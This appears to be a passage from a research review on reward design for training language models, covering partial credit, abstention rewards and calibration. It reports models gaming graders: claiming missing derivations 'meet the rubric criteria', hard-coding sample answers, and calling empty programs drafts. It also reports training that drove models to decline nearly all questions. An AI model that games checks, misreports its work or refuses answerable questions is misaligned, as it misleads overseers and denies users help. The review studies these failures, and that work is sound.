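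If abstaining gets no reward, partial credit for failed attempts makes an attempt score higher than an abstention, even when the model is certain to fail. Suppose a model responds to an impossible problem eight times, with six failed programs and two abstentions. Answer-only reward gives all eight responses 0, so GRPO makes no change. If each failed program gets 0.3 instead, the programs have an advantage of +0.58 and the abstentions −1.73. These advantages would be the same if each failed program got only 0.01, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation.

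Designers can reduce the credit for poor attempts. *RefineRL* (2026) squares the share of tests that a program passes before its first failure, so passing 3 of 10 earns 0.09 instead of 0.3. If abstaining earned 0.5 and a failed attempt earned 0.09, the chance of full success above which attempting scores better than abstaining would rise back to 45%. *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks* (2026) gives 0.25 to a change that meets 3 of 12 requested checks, but nothing to one that meets all 12 and breaks an existing test.

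None of these rules scores the model's statements about its program. A model that writes "this fails on large inputs" gets the same reward as one that presents the same code as a finished solution.

### Test-share rewards in code

Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) made the most careful comparison in *Exploring Pass-Rate Reward in Reinforcement Learning for Code Generation*. They trained three models on programming problems, changing only whether the reward was the share of tests passed or 1 for passing them all. They also trained one of the models with RLOO, which compares each response's reward with the average reward of the others. The table shows the share of test problems solved in one attempt and in at least one of sixteen attempts.

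| Model and algorithm | One attempt: all-or-nothing → test share | Sixteen attempts: all-or-nothing → test share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, GRPO | 40.6% → 40.9% | 57.6% → 55.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B, RLOO | 41.0% → 40.8% | 58.8% → 57.1% |
| Qwen3-4B, GRPO | 46.4% → 44.2% | 59.1% → 56.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, GRPO | 22.9% → 22.8% | 30.5% → 28.8% |

With GRPO, rewarding the first model for the share of tests it passed sped up its early learning, but the advantage later disappeared. Neither giving harder tests more weight nor switching to the all-or-nothing reward after a third of the run made much difference.

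Li and colleagues examined 392 problems on which none of the model's sixteen programs passed every test. They had DeepSeek-R1 sort the failures into programs that needed a small repair and programs that took the wrong approach, for instance by fitting the tests or running far too slowly. Both kinds appeared on 318 problems, and on 116 of those (36.5%) the best-scoring program with the wrong approach passed more tests than the best-scoring repairable one. In one case, a brute-force program passed 84% of the tests before running out of time, so it looked nearly finished even though it needed a different algorithm.

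*Magistral* (2025), which describes a reasoning model from the French company Mistral, reports a similar result. Rewarding the model for the share of tests its code passed, instead of only for passing them all, reduced by two-thirds the amount of data discarded because its rewards were identical. But after 250 steps, the model scored 2% lower on LiveCodeBench, a set of competitive programming problems.

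### What models say about unfinished programs

There is little direct evidence on honesty. Li and colleagues measured only whether programs passed their tests, and the *Magistral* comparison covered accuracy and response length. Neither measured how often a model presented a failing program as finished.

The closest observation comes from *Agnostics* (2025), which describes a way to train models in less common programming languages. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B to write Lua and, in two extra runs, gave a reward of 0.2 to programs that ran without error but printed the wrong output. The partial reward rose faster than the full reward. In the responses they inspected, the model often described its program as a "draft" and then wrote one that ignored the problem, for instance by printing only "0".

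On held-out problems from the same source as the training data, the two partial-credit models solved 13% and 16%, compared with 25% for the model trained without partial credit. On a second benchmark, they solved 19% and 20%, compared with 23%. That difference may be noise, because other runs with the ordinary reward scored as low as 20%.

The word "draft" indicates that the program is unfinished, but it also suggests a real attempt at the problem. The researchers didn't count how often the word appeared or check whether models trained with the ordinary reward also used it.

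*X-Coder* counts a related behaviour, special-casing, in which a program checks for particular inputs instead of solving the problem. After training with a test-share reward, the researchers read 700 of the model's programs. Fifty-six contained memorised answers to the sample cases and four printed a constant or similarly empty guess, 8.6% in total. Fifty-nine of these 60 failed every hidden test, and the other also contained a correct general solution, so special-casing added almost nothing to the model's benchmark score. *X-Coder* has no comparison run with an all-or-nothing reward, so partial credit may not be the cause.

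In one example from *X-Coder*, a model that was running out of space wrote "We abandon", said it would output a solution for the sample, and then introduced code as a known accepted submission from a contest. This is a single case, and *X-Coder* doesn't trace it to the reward.

### Word overlap in question answering

Word overlap can reward honesty about partial knowledge. Suppose the reference is still "12 May 1764" and the model knows only the month and year. "May 1764" scores 0.8. Adding a day raises the score to 1 if the day is right and lowers it to 0.67 if it is wrong, so guessing improves the expected score only if the guess has more than a 40% chance of being right. Under exact match, "May 1764" scores 0, so guessing the day can only help. But "I don't know" scores 0 under both rules, while a date with only the year right scores 0.33 under word overlap.

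F1 also penalizes extra words. *ZeroSearch* (2025) adopted it after a model trained with what the paper calls exact match began writing very long answers, which were more likely to include the right one. Strict exact match would have given those answers no credit, so the checker was presumably less strict.

Studies of search agents, which are models that query a search engine before answering, disagree about whether training with F1 improves accuracy over training with exact match. *R1-Searcher* (2025) reported better results with F1. *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) found the opposite. Its 7-billion-parameter model averaged 39.1% accuracy on seven question sets after F1 training and 42.2% after exact-match training.

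The F1 run went wrong because the model stopped giving answers. Its accuracy on the questions it did answer stayed about the same, whereas it would have risen if the model had been declining the questions it was likely to miss. Not answering also had no reward advantage, since a missing answer earns 0 and a wrong one earns 0 or more. Xu and colleagues fixed the problem by subtracting 0.1 from the reward for a response without an answer and 0.1 for one without a search, which raised accuracy to 42.9%.

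Jayadas, Plaat and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards for Small Search Agents*, saw no such collapse. They did three training runs of a 0.8-billion-parameter model under each of three rewards: exact match, F1, and F1 with a minimum of 0.1 for any well-formed answer. At the same point in training, average accuracy was 27.1% with exact match, 30.5% with F1, and 30.7% with F1 and the minimum.

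Much of that gain seems to come from finishing more often. On questions that require several facts, the exact-match models failed to finish 22.8% of their attempts, compared with 12.7% for F1 and 5.0% for F1 with the minimum. Among finished attempts that used two searches, the exact-match models were the most accurate, at 38.6%, and those with the minimum were the least accurate, at 34.1%. These accuracies are not directly comparable because the three groups finished different questions, but the pattern is what one would expect if rewarding well-formed wrong answers produces more answers of lower quality.

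A partial-credit score can also hide a decline in accuracy. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practitioners' account of training, a search agent's F1 reward stayed at 0.50 while its exact-match accuracy fell from 26.8% to 19.9%.

Neither Xu and colleagues nor Jayadas and colleagues tested whether their models would abstain when they lacked the evidence to answer. *EchoSpec* (2026) tested this for exact-match training, which cut abstention on questions with deleted evidence from 47% to between 3% and 14%. The same test on a model trained with F1 would show whether partial credit reduces abstention even more.

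### Rubric points and false additions

Many rubrics award points for what a response includes and deduct nothing for false statements. If a claim has a chance *q* of earning *w* points, adding it earns *qw* on average, so including any claim that might match an item raises the expected score. If the rubric deducts *v* points for a false claim, adding the claim raises the expected score only when *q* is above *v*/(*w* + *v*), which is the abstention threshold applied to a single claim.

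In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on medical and scientific questions with rubrics whose items all had positive weights. They used either a weak grader, GPT-4o-mini, or a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B, and checked the results with three frontier models.

Every 25 training steps, the researchers looked at the rubric items for which the model had newly gained credit. With the weak grader, the share of these items for which all three frontier models rejected the credit rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. With the stronger grader, it stayed between 15% and 28%. In about a sixth of the wrongly credited cases, the grader had inferred a claim that the response never stated.

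A better grader did not solve the underlying problem. Judges who used the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges who didn't use it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less factually correct, relevant and concise, and their overall quality had declined. This pattern is expected when a rubric rewards coverage and doesn't penalize errors. However, the evidence linking this pattern to longer responses with more claims is correlational, and the experiment doesn't show whether the model had any sign that its false additions were doubtful.

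In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) provide the clearest measurements of false claims about unfinished work. They first fine-tuned a model on answers from a larger model that could see the rubric, then ran reinforcement learning with rubric rewards on scientific questions. These rubrics also had only positive items. After 600 steps, a keyword search flagged 75.2% of responses for mentioning the rubric or describing their own correctness, structure or length.

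One task was to derive a Boltzmann distribution, a formula from statistical physics, under a spacing constraint. The response stated that the derivation was present, that the answer was at least 7,000 words long and that it "meets the rubric criteria". The judge gave it full marks. Another model's response, which actually included equations, scored 0.648.

The researchers then had the same judge regrade the flagged responses without giving credit for such claims alone. The model's average score fell from 0.830 to 0.404, which means much of the content it had claimed to include was missing.

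The other model had the same rubric reward, but in its first stage it learned to match the larger model's word-by-word predictions on responses the smaller model had written. The search flagged only 1.7% of its answers, and regrading lowered its score only from 0.894 to 0.889. The result depended on what the model did before reinforcement learning as well as on the reward, as it did for the puzzle models whose reasoning improved after a few worked solutions.

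*Rubric Dropout* (2026) proposes a different remedy, randomly dropping some rubric items at each training step. This makes it harder for a model to earn points with a fixed template. The method doesn't penalize false statements, so a model can still gain points by adding doubtful claims.

### Several answers with probabilities

A model that must give one answer has to leave out other plausible ones. In *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B to give three different answers in one response, each with a confidence. The reward is the number of right answers minus the average Brier score of the three confidences. A related reward gives a fixed bonus if the right answer is among those offered. Tan and colleagues trace it to work from 1966.

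In one example, a 61-year-old man has a fever and chest pain and is coughing up blood. The model answered pulmonary embolism (45%), pneumonia (35%) and tuberculosis (20%). The answer key lists nine possible conditions, including the second and third but not the first. The reward is therefore

2 − (0.45² + 0.65² + 0.80²)/3 ≈ 1.58.

Reporting honest confidences still earns the highest expected reward, because the Brier score is proper. But the correctness rewards are summed while the Brier scores are averaged, so calibration counts for a third as much relative to correctness as it does with one answer.

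A second version of the reward counts right answers and ignores confidence, so it doesn't penalize wrong answers. In both versions, the model must give exactly three distinct answers, and duplicates reduce the whole reward to zero. A model that can produce only one plausible diagnosis must still name two more, and it can express doubt about them only in the version with confidences.

Puri and colleagues tested the method on three tasks. In DDXPlus, the model lists possible diagnoses based on a patient's symptoms and history. In a modified HotpotQA, each question has one right answer, but the researchers removed one or both of the passages needed to find it. In MBPP, the model writes short Python programs. They compared the three-answer models with models trained to give one answer, which they sampled three times. Coverage measures how many right answers a set of three contains.

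| Task and measure | One answer | One answer with confidence | Three answers | Three answers with confidences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DDXPlus, coverage | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.79 | 0.77 |
| DDXPlus, top answer right | 50% | 55% | 42% | 43% |
| DDXPlus, ECE of top answer | 0.34 | 0.02 | 0.16 | 0.01 |
| HotpotQA, coverage | 0.17 | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.27 |
| HotpotQA, top answer right | 19% | 17% | 19% | 19% |
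| HotpotQA, ECE of top answer | 0.48 | 0.13 | 0.38 | 0.31 |
| MBPP, coverage | 0.98 | 0.89 | 1.35 | 1.38 |
| MBPP, top answer right | 29% | 27% | 49% | 48% |
| MBPP, ECE of top answer | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.37 |

Coverage improved on every task. Asking a one-answer model for three answers helped less. In that setup, coverage on DDXPlus was 0.67 for the model trained without confidence and 0.49 for the one trained with it. Giving three answers in one response also used fewer tokens than sampling three times (677 compared with 1,191 on DDXPlus, for the versions without confidence). The exact coverage figures are somewhat uncertain because the paper defines coverage as a share but labels it as a number per set, and another of its tables gives 0.68 instead of 0.79 for three answers on DDXPlus.

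The main drawback on DDXPlus was a less accurate top answer, which was right 43% of the time instead of 55% when the models also gave confidences. A doctor who wants a list of conditions to rule out might accept that, but someone who reads only the top answer would be worse off.

On HotpotQA, the model that gave three answers was less well calibrated than the model that gave one answer with a confidence. The ECE of its top answer was 0.31, compared with 0.13. It tended to make its three confidences add up to 100%, although the right answer was among the three less than 30% of the time. The rules allowed a lower total, and an honest model would have earned more by giving one. Puri and colleagues attribute the problem to a habit that the model had before reinforcement learning and didn't explore enough to lose. GRPO's division by the standard deviation is a known source of overconfidence, but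 they had already removed it, so it can't be the explanation.

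## Training experiments: credit for declining to answer

Credit for abstaining should weaken the incentive to guess, which partial credit strengthens. Wei and colleagues tested abstention credit in TruthRL with a reward of +1 for a right answer, 0 for an abstention and −1 for a wrong answer. They compared this with a binary reward that also gave −1 for abstaining, and kept everything else the same.

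### What the extra abstentions cost

In the main runs, the researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on CRAG, a set of factual questions supplied with web pages. They tested both models on CRAG and on three question sets not used in training: Natural Questions, which mostly asks for a single fact, and HotpotQA and MuSiQue, which require a model to combine several facts. They ran each test with and without retrieved documents. The prompt always told the model to write "I don't know" if it was uncertain.

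The table shows half the results. Its last column shows roughly how many right answers the model lost for every 100 extra abstentions. This is the fall in right answers as a percentage of the fall in all answers.

| Model and test | Accuracy: binary → three-level | Hallucination rate: binary → three-level | Right answers lost per 100 extra abstentions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, documents, CRAG | 60.3% → 56.6% | 39.5% → 19.4% | 16 |
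| Llama, documents, Natural Questions | 59.5% → 53.7% | 40.5% → 24.9% | 27 |
| Llama, documents, HotpotQA | 62.9% → 52.3% | 37.0% → 14.9% | 32 |
| Llama, documents, MuSiQue | 26.1% → 15.0% | 73.7% → 15.9% | 16 |
| Qwen, no documents, CRAG | 35.3% → 24.9% | 64.5% → 8.7% | 16 |
| Qwen, no documents, Natural Questions | 31.9% → 23.5% | 67.8% → 25.0% | 16 |
| Qwen, no documents, HotpotQA | 34.1% → 22.5% | 65.3% → 12.7% | 18 |
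| Qwen, no documents, MuSiQue | 13.2% → 3.6% | 84.8% → 5.3% | 11 |

With a penalty of 1, abstaining raises the reward if fewer than half of the abandoned answers would have been right, so all eight trades raised it. But a user who thinks a wrong answer does only a quarter as much harm as a right one does good should give up at most 20 right answers per 100 abstentions. For that user, the Llama model declined too often on Natural Questions and HotpotQA.

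The Qwen model lost almost three-quarters of its right answers on MuSiQue. It declined 91% of the questions and got only 40% of the rest right. Its truthfulness score (accuracy minus the hallucination rate) was −1.7, slightly worse than the 0 it would have earned by declining everything.

Wei and colleagues also compared TruthRL with methods that don't use this reward. One of them, R-Tuning, fine-tunes a model to write "I don't know" on questions it can't answer. On CRAG with documents, Llama got 48.4% right and 33.1% wrong with R-Tuning, both worse than with TruthRL. Ordinary fine-tuning on the reference answers gave 50.7% right and 49.3% wrong, with no abstentions. Without documents, Qwen had a slightly lower average hallucination rate with R-Tuning than with TruthRL (11.3% compared with 12.9%), but it answered only about half as many questions correctly.

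### Which questions the models declined

The Llama model's extra abstentions on CRAG were concentrated on questions it would probably have got wrong. It lost 16 right answers for every 100 extra abstentions. Declining questions at random would also have reduced its errors, but the model would have lost about 60 right answers per 100 extra abstentions.

Wei and colleagues tested this directly on a subset of CRAG questions that almost none of the methods answered correctly. TruthRL declined 84.5% of them and got the rest wrong, while the model trained with the binary reward got nearly all of them wrong. The 84.5% partly reflects how they chose the subset, which leaves out most questions that TruthRL got right. On the full test, which is a fairer baseline, abstentions made up 55% of the responses that were not correct, well below the share on the hard subset.

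TruthRL improved some results without making the model decline much more often. On questions that name the candidates, such as "Which is larger, A or B?", the original Llama model got 49.5% right and declined 10.7%. After TruthRL, it got 68.9% right and declined 14.6%. On GSM8K's school mathematics problems, accuracy rose from 83.0% to 84.6%, and the trained model declined 2.7%.

*Honesty over Accuracy* provides similar evidence from logic puzzles in which the model has to work out who is lying. The researchers trained Qwen3-1.7B with different penalties for wrong answers. With a penalty of 1, the model declined about 60% of the hard puzzles and 10% of the easier ones, and its error rate fell from about 15% to below 2%. With a penalty of 10, it declined 97% of the easier puzzles about 80 steps into training, but only 10% by step 300. With a penalty of 20, it ended up declining every puzzle.

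The same researchers trained Qwen3.5-4B on difficult problems from MATH. A penalty of 1 reduced wrong answers from 11.4% to 6.25% and lowered accuracy by about one percentage point. A penalty of 10 reduced wrong answers to 2.75%, but the model then declined 34% of the problems, and about three-quarters of those abstentions replaced right answers. The reward still favors these abstentions, because a penalty of 10 makes answering worthwhile only when the chance of being right is above 91%, but most students would be poorly served by a model that withheld so many right answers to avoid a few wrong ones.

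A model that declines a reasoning problem can sometimes solve it on another attempt. On the logic puzzles, the model trained with a penalty of 1 got 77.5% right and declined 19.5% on its first attempt. The researchers then asked again whenever it declined, up to 64 attempts in all. It ended with 92.5% right and 0.5% declined, while wrong answers rose from 3% to 7%. About four in five of the new answers were right. The model seems to decline when a particular line of reasoning fails.

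Selectivity is not guaranteed, since Bottman and Oblomkov found little of it at any penalty on GSM8K.

### Telling the reward what the model knows

The three-level reward gives an abstention the same score whether or not the model could have answered. Wei and colleagues tried to improve on this by first measuring what the model knew. They sampled 256 responses to each training question and labelled the question "out of knowledge" if none was correct. On those questions, they gave +1 for abstaining and −1 for any answer, and they kept the ordinary reward for the rest.

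These labels improved results with the binary reward but not with the three-level one. The figures below are averages over the four tests for the Llama model with documents.

| Reward | Truthfulness score | Hallucination rate |
|---|---|---|
| Binary | 4.5 | 47.7% |
| Binary with knowledge labels | 11.7 | 38.3% |
| Three-level | 25.6 | 18.8% |
| Three-level with knowledge labels | 23.2 | 18.9% |

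Wei and colleagues suggest that the labels go out of date as the model learns. The labels are also crude, because a question the model gets right once in 256 attempts counts as known. Under the binary version, abstaining on such a question still earns −1, even though an answer would almost certainly be wrong.

Adding a score for reasoning quality didn't help much either. The best version raised the share of responses with good reasoning from 56.6% to 59.1% but lowered the truthfulness score on CRAG from 37.2 to 36.1. The judge scored reasoning on whether it supplied the information needed to answer the question. The reasoning behind the original model's abstentions scored 0% by that standard, so the judge could not reward a model for reasoning well about why it should decline.

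### How much an abstention should earn

In another test on CRAG, Wei and colleagues changed the reward for abstaining but kept the rewards of +1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones.

| Abstention reward | Abstention threshold | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 25% | 57.7% | 26.9% | 15.4% |
| 0 | 50% | 56.6% | 19.4% | 24.0% |
| 0.5 | 75% | 50.5% | 15.8% | 33.7% |

The paper concludes that a reward of 0 for abstaining is best because it gives the highest truthfulness score. But that score also counts an abstention as 0, so the test favours the model trained with that reward. If each abstention counted as half a point, the model trained with 0.5 would score 51.6 and the one trained with 0 would score 49.2. The results show that a designer can move the model along a trade-off by changing the reward, but they don't show that one setting is right for everyone.

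*Rewarding Intellectual Humility* (Jha, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) varied the same reward on MedMCQA, a set of multiple-choice questions from medical entrance exams. The study added "I don't know" to each question's four options and trained two small models with GRPO.

| Abstention reward | Abstention threshold | Granite-3.3-2B: right / wrong / declined | Qwen3-4B: right / wrong / declined |
|---|---|---|---|
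| Before training | – | 45% / 49% / 7% | 65% / 27% / 7% |
| −0.5 | 25% | 49% / 51% / 0% | 61% / 39% / 0% |
| −0.25 | 37.5% | 46% / 46% / 7% | 60% / 33% / 7% |
| 0 | 50% | 15% / 6% / 78% | 56% / 27% / 16% |
| 0.3 | 65% | 0% / 0% / 100% | 48% / 10% / 41% |

Neither model declined any questions when declining scored −0.5. This makes sense, because a random guess among four options is right 25% of the time, which is exactly the threshold at which answering and declining have the same expected score.

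Jha and colleagues attribute the difference between the models to size, suggesting that the larger one is better calibrated. A simpler explanation is that the models differed in accuracy before training. The Granite model was right on 48% of the questions it answered, just below the 50% threshold at which it began to decline most questions. The Qwen model was right on 71%, above every threshold in the table. This pattern fits Che and colleagues' collapse law.

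The benefit for the Qwen model was smaller than it looks. With an abstention reward of 0, its share of wrong answers was the same as before training, and its share of right answers was about ten points lower. With a reward of 0.3, its share of wrong answers fell by 17 points, but so did its share of right answers. The test had only about 100 questions, so each percentage could easily be off by several points.

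TruthRL gives better evidence on the effect of model size. On CRAG with documents, it cut the hallucination rate from 45.4% to 16.2% for a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model, from 27.1% to 18.2% for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model, and from 26.4% to 17.3% for a 70-billion-parameter Llama model. Larger models gained less because they already made fewer errors. The smallest Qwen model lost seven points of accuracy, while the accuracy of the two largest models changed by two points or less. These comparisons are with the original models, since TruthRL reports no binary-reward runs at these sizes.

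### "I don't know" as a learned phrase

On MATH, a free-response benchmark, Jha and colleagues' Granite model declined to answer only 0.03% of problems before training, so reinforcement learning had almost no abstentions to reward. After training with an abstention reward of −0.25, it declined none.

They therefore fine-tuned the model to abstain before starting reinforcement learning. In one version, they replaced a random 30% of the answers in the fine-tuning data with "I don't know". In the other, they followed R-Tuning and replaced only the answers to questions the model had got wrong. Both versions used medical questions for this stage.

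| Training on MATH | Right | Wrong | Declined | Share of given answers that were right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning only | 66% | 34% | 0% | 66% |
| Random abstentions first | 35% | 26% | 39% | 57% |
| R-Tuning first | 21% | 34% | 44% | 39% |

These models were less accurate on the problems they answered, whereas a model that declined the problems it was likely to miss would be more accurate on the rest. Compared with reinforcement learning alone, the random version's share of right answers fell by 31 points, while its share of wrong answers fell by only 8. Part of the loss could come from damage to the model's mathematical ability, and the runs also used different abstention rewards (−0.25 for the first and −0.5 for the others). Even so, the models had apparently learned to say "I don't know" but not to recognize which problems they were likely to miss.

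R-Tuning had a similar effect in the TruthRL experiments. After fine-tuning on CRAG, the Llama model declined 91.3% of GSM8K problems and solved 2.4%, compared with 83% for the original model. Training with TruthRL on the same questions did not have this effect, perhaps because reinforcement learning makes abstaining less likely whenever most of the model's sampled answers are right.

An inaccurate checker can also train a model to decline to answer. When Wei and colleagues replaced their judge model with a simple rule-based checker, the trained model declined about 96% of CRAG questions and got essentially none right. A rule-based checker rejects correct answers worded differently from the reference. If it rejects enough of them, answering scores worse than abstaining, even on questions the model can answer correctly.

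### Setting the reward question by question

A fixed reward for abstaining can be too large on easy questions and too small on hard ones. In *To Answer or to Abstain*, Zhang, Fan and colleagues (2026) addressed this problem for search agents, which can improve their chances by looking for more evidence before they answer or decline. They trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct to search Wikipedia, with a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one.

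Zhang and colleagues first found that a very small fixed reward for declining could ruin training. When they began reinforcement learning without first teaching the model to search, a reward of 0.05 for declining led it to decline 99.9% of questions. In theory, it should have declined only when its chance of being right was below 5%, and the same training without this reward reached 49% accuracy. They explain that declining is much easier to learn than a search with several steps. GRPO probably made this worse because it divides by the standard deviation, which cancels the size of the abstention reward in a group with no right answers.

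Their method, AWA-RL, sets the reward for each question from the model's earlier success rate *p* on it. The starting value is

*r* = 1 − *p*^*γ*,

where *p* is at least 0.05 and *γ* is a "courage" setting between 0 and 1. With *γ* at 0.2, declining earns 0.45 on a question the model had answered correctly 5% of the time, 0.13 at 50% and 0.02 at 90%. Because a wrong answer earns 0 and a right one 1, these numbers are also the abstention thresholds. A second adjustment lowers the reward when a batch contains more abstentions than the earlier success rates predict, and raises it when there are too few.

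The table gives results for models that first learned to search from 5,000 worked examples. The figures are averages over HotpotQA, MuSiQue and 2WikiMultiHopQA, another set of questions that require several facts.

| Reward for declining | Right | Wrong | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.2% | 43.6% | 1.2% |
| Fixed at 0.2 | 48.8% | 27.3% | 23.9% |
| Fixed at 0.8 | 42.6% | 13.3% | 44.1% |
| AWA-RL, *γ* = 0.2 | 52.9% | 27.9% | 19.2% |
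| AWA-RL, *γ* = 1 | 45.8% | 15.9% | 38.3% |

AWA-RL (*γ* = 0.2) and the fixed reward of 0.2 produced almost the same share of wrong answers, but AWA-RL's share of right answers was four percentage points higher. This is better evidence of selectivity than a lower error rate alone, because both models had learned to decline. AWA-RL also avoided the collapse when the model started without worked examples, ending with 45.9% of questions answered correctly and 24.6% declined.

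Zhang and colleagues acknowledge a drawback of tying the reward to past success, but did not measure it. Models tend to do worse on questions about minority cultures and other under-represented subjects. The method would teach a model to decline those questions more often, so people who ask about these subjects would get fewer answers.

*TIAR* (Pan, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) instead estimates each question's difficulty during training, using the eight responses GRPO samples for it. It starts from TruthRL's reward and adds 1 − 2*p̂* to the advantage of every abstention, where *p̂* is the share of attempted answers that are right. An abstention gets a bonus of 1 if all the attempts failed and a deduction of 1 if they all succeeded.

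They adjust the advantage because changing the reward would also affect the other responses in the group. On a hard question, a higher reward for abstaining raises the group's average reward, which weakens the reinforcement of a rare correct answer. When they changed the reward instead, average accuracy fell by 0.76 points.

Pan and colleagues' method keeps the fixed 50% threshold of the three-level reward, although they present it as a way to escape that threshold. With *R* right and *W* wrong answers in a group, the bonus equals (*W* − *R*)/(*W* + *R*), which is positive only when *W* is greater than *R*. TruthRL already encourages abstaining only under that condition, so the bonus strengthens the existing incentive without changing its direction.

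That may be why the gains were so small. The researchers trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B and tested them on AbstentionBench, a collection of datasets that mix answerable and unanswerable questions. The main measure was an F1 score that combines the share of unanswerable questions the model declined with the share of its abstentions that were justified. With Llama, TIAR beat TruthRL on 17 of 31 datasets, which is close to what chance would produce. According to the TIAR paper's abstract, the method had the best score in five of six categories. In the table of representative datasets, however, TIAR with Llama led alone on one dataset and tied for the lead on another, while TIAR with Qwen led alone on two and tied on another.

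On a set of questions with unknown answers, TIAR's score rose from 95.8 to 97.9 because the model wrongly declined one fewer question. All results come from a single training run of 20 steps, so differences of this size are weak evidence.

### Refusals that explain what is missing

"I don't know" is often less useful than an explanation of what would make the question answerable. Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) reward both in *Abstain-R1*. One of their questions defines *x* and asks for *x*² + *y* without defining *y*. A response that says "I don't know" earns 0.3, and another 0.7 if it also identifies the missing information, as judged by a small model. This discourages stock refusals, which they criticise in earlier work.

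On solvable questions, a right answer scores 1, a wrong answer 0 and "I don't know" −1. As under Shi and colleagues' reward, a model that is sure a question is solvable scores higher by guessing than by admitting ignorance, but here the admission is also penalized. If the model's answer would certainly be wrong, refusing without an explanation has a higher expected reward than answering only if the chance that the question is unanswerable is above 77%. If the refusal includes a correct explanation, the threshold is 50%.

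Liang and colleagues report that their 3-billion-parameter model handled unanswerable questions about as well as much larger systems, including DeepSeek-R1, and still performed well on answerable ones. They fine-tuned it on 4,600 examples before reinforcement learning, and say it learned to explain what was missing mainly during that fine-tuning.

### Judging evidence without an answer key

All these rewards need a reference answer or a label indicating that none exists, but many real decisions have neither. In *Trainable Boundary-Keeping Where No Formal Answer Exists*, Yin (2026) studied one such task: deciding whether the available evidence supports a causal claim. The flawed claims contained errors such as confounding, where a third factor explains the apparent effect, or survivorship bias, where the data leave out the failures. In the prompt, Yin told the model to act on the analysis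 and didn't ask whether it was sound.

Yin fine-tuned Qwen2.5-14B on examples and then ran GRPO, with another language model judging the responses. The reward included a penalty for refusing sound claims. As a control, Yin trained a second model the same way but with the claims and answers mismatched.

| Model | Correct refusals of 40 flawed claims | False refusals of sound claims |
|---|---|---|
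| Original | 25% | 8.9% |
| General reasoning model | 10% | 28.5% |
| Trained | 100% | 1.1% |
| Trained on mismatched pairs | 5% | 91.1% |

The trained model refused more flawed claims and fewer sound ones, so it had not simply become more cautious. When it refused a claim, it named the error. However, only five of the 281 sound claims were of kinds not used in training, so it may have learned to recognise familiar examples.

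The control also shows how easily an automatic judge can wrongly accept a refusal. The judge accepted 56.2% of the refusals and other responses that the mismatched model gave to flawed claims, while raters who didn't know which model had written them accepted 5%. These raters were also language models, so the study lacks a check by human experts, and Yin did not record which models they were.

It also can't establish that the reward helped, because the model already refused all 40 flawed claims after the fine-tuning stage alone, leaving GRPO nothing to improve. In a separate test, all four models almost never actively checked numbers and calculations, including the one that refused every flawed claim.

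## Training experiments: scoring stated confidence

Damani and colleagues trained models to write a probability beside each answer instead of rewarding them for abstaining. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), sets the reward to correctness minus the Brier score. A model scores highest under this rule by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right.

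### RLCR on familiar and unfamiliar questions

The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B on 20,000 HotpotQA questions, each with eight paragraphs of text. They removed one of the two paragraphs needed for the answer from a third of the questions and both from another third, so the text often contained too little information to be sure of the answer. The model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of what might be wrong, and a confidence between 0 and 1. The researchers trained a second model on the same questions but rewarded it only for correct answers. Because this training didn't include stating confidence, they added an unfinished sentence to the end of each response for the model to complete with a confidence number.

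They tested both on HotpotQA questions with all the evidence present, and on six unfamiliar sets covering trivia, science, mathematics and common sense.

| Model | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Unfamiliar sets: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Answer-only | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

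After answer-only training, the model stated 85% to 100% confidence whatever the question, both on HotpotQA and on the unfamiliar datasets. Its ECE was therefore close to its error rate, 37% on HotpotQA and 46% on the rest. The original model's figures imply an average confidence of about 93% on both, and training raised that slightly. Calibration seems to have improved on HotpotQA, where a 23-point rise in accuracy more than offset the added confidence, and to have worsened on the unfamiliar datasets, where accuracy hardly changed and the gap between confidence and accuracy widened.

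RLCR's ECE of 0.03 is impressive but easy to overrate. A model that got 62% of HotpotQA answers right and stated 62% confidence in every answer would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.24. RLCR's Brier score was 0.21, so its stated confidence carried some information about individual answers, but not much.

The averages for the unfamiliar sets also hide a lot of variation.

| Test | Accuracy: answer-only → RLCR | ECE: answer-only → RLCR |
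|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA (obscure facts) | 12.4% → 12.1% | 0.88 → 0.34 |
| GPQA (graduate science) | 39.5% → 41.5% | 0.60 → 0.16 |
| MATH-500 | 38.6% → 45.4% | 0.61 → 0.19 |
| TriviaQA | 62.2% → 60.8% | 0.38 → 0.06 |
| GSM8K | 80.1% → 86.3% | 0.20 → 0.20 |
| CommonsenseQA | 90.8% → 91.3% | 0.09 → 0.30 |

The answer-only model scores better on CommonsenseQA because its near-total confidence is close to its 91% accuracy there. RLCR must have been underconfident on that test, with an average confidence of roughly 60%. On SimpleQA its average confidence was roughly 45%, far above its accuracy. RLCR's confidence correctly fell from CommonsenseQA to SimpleQA, but by much less than its accuracy did.

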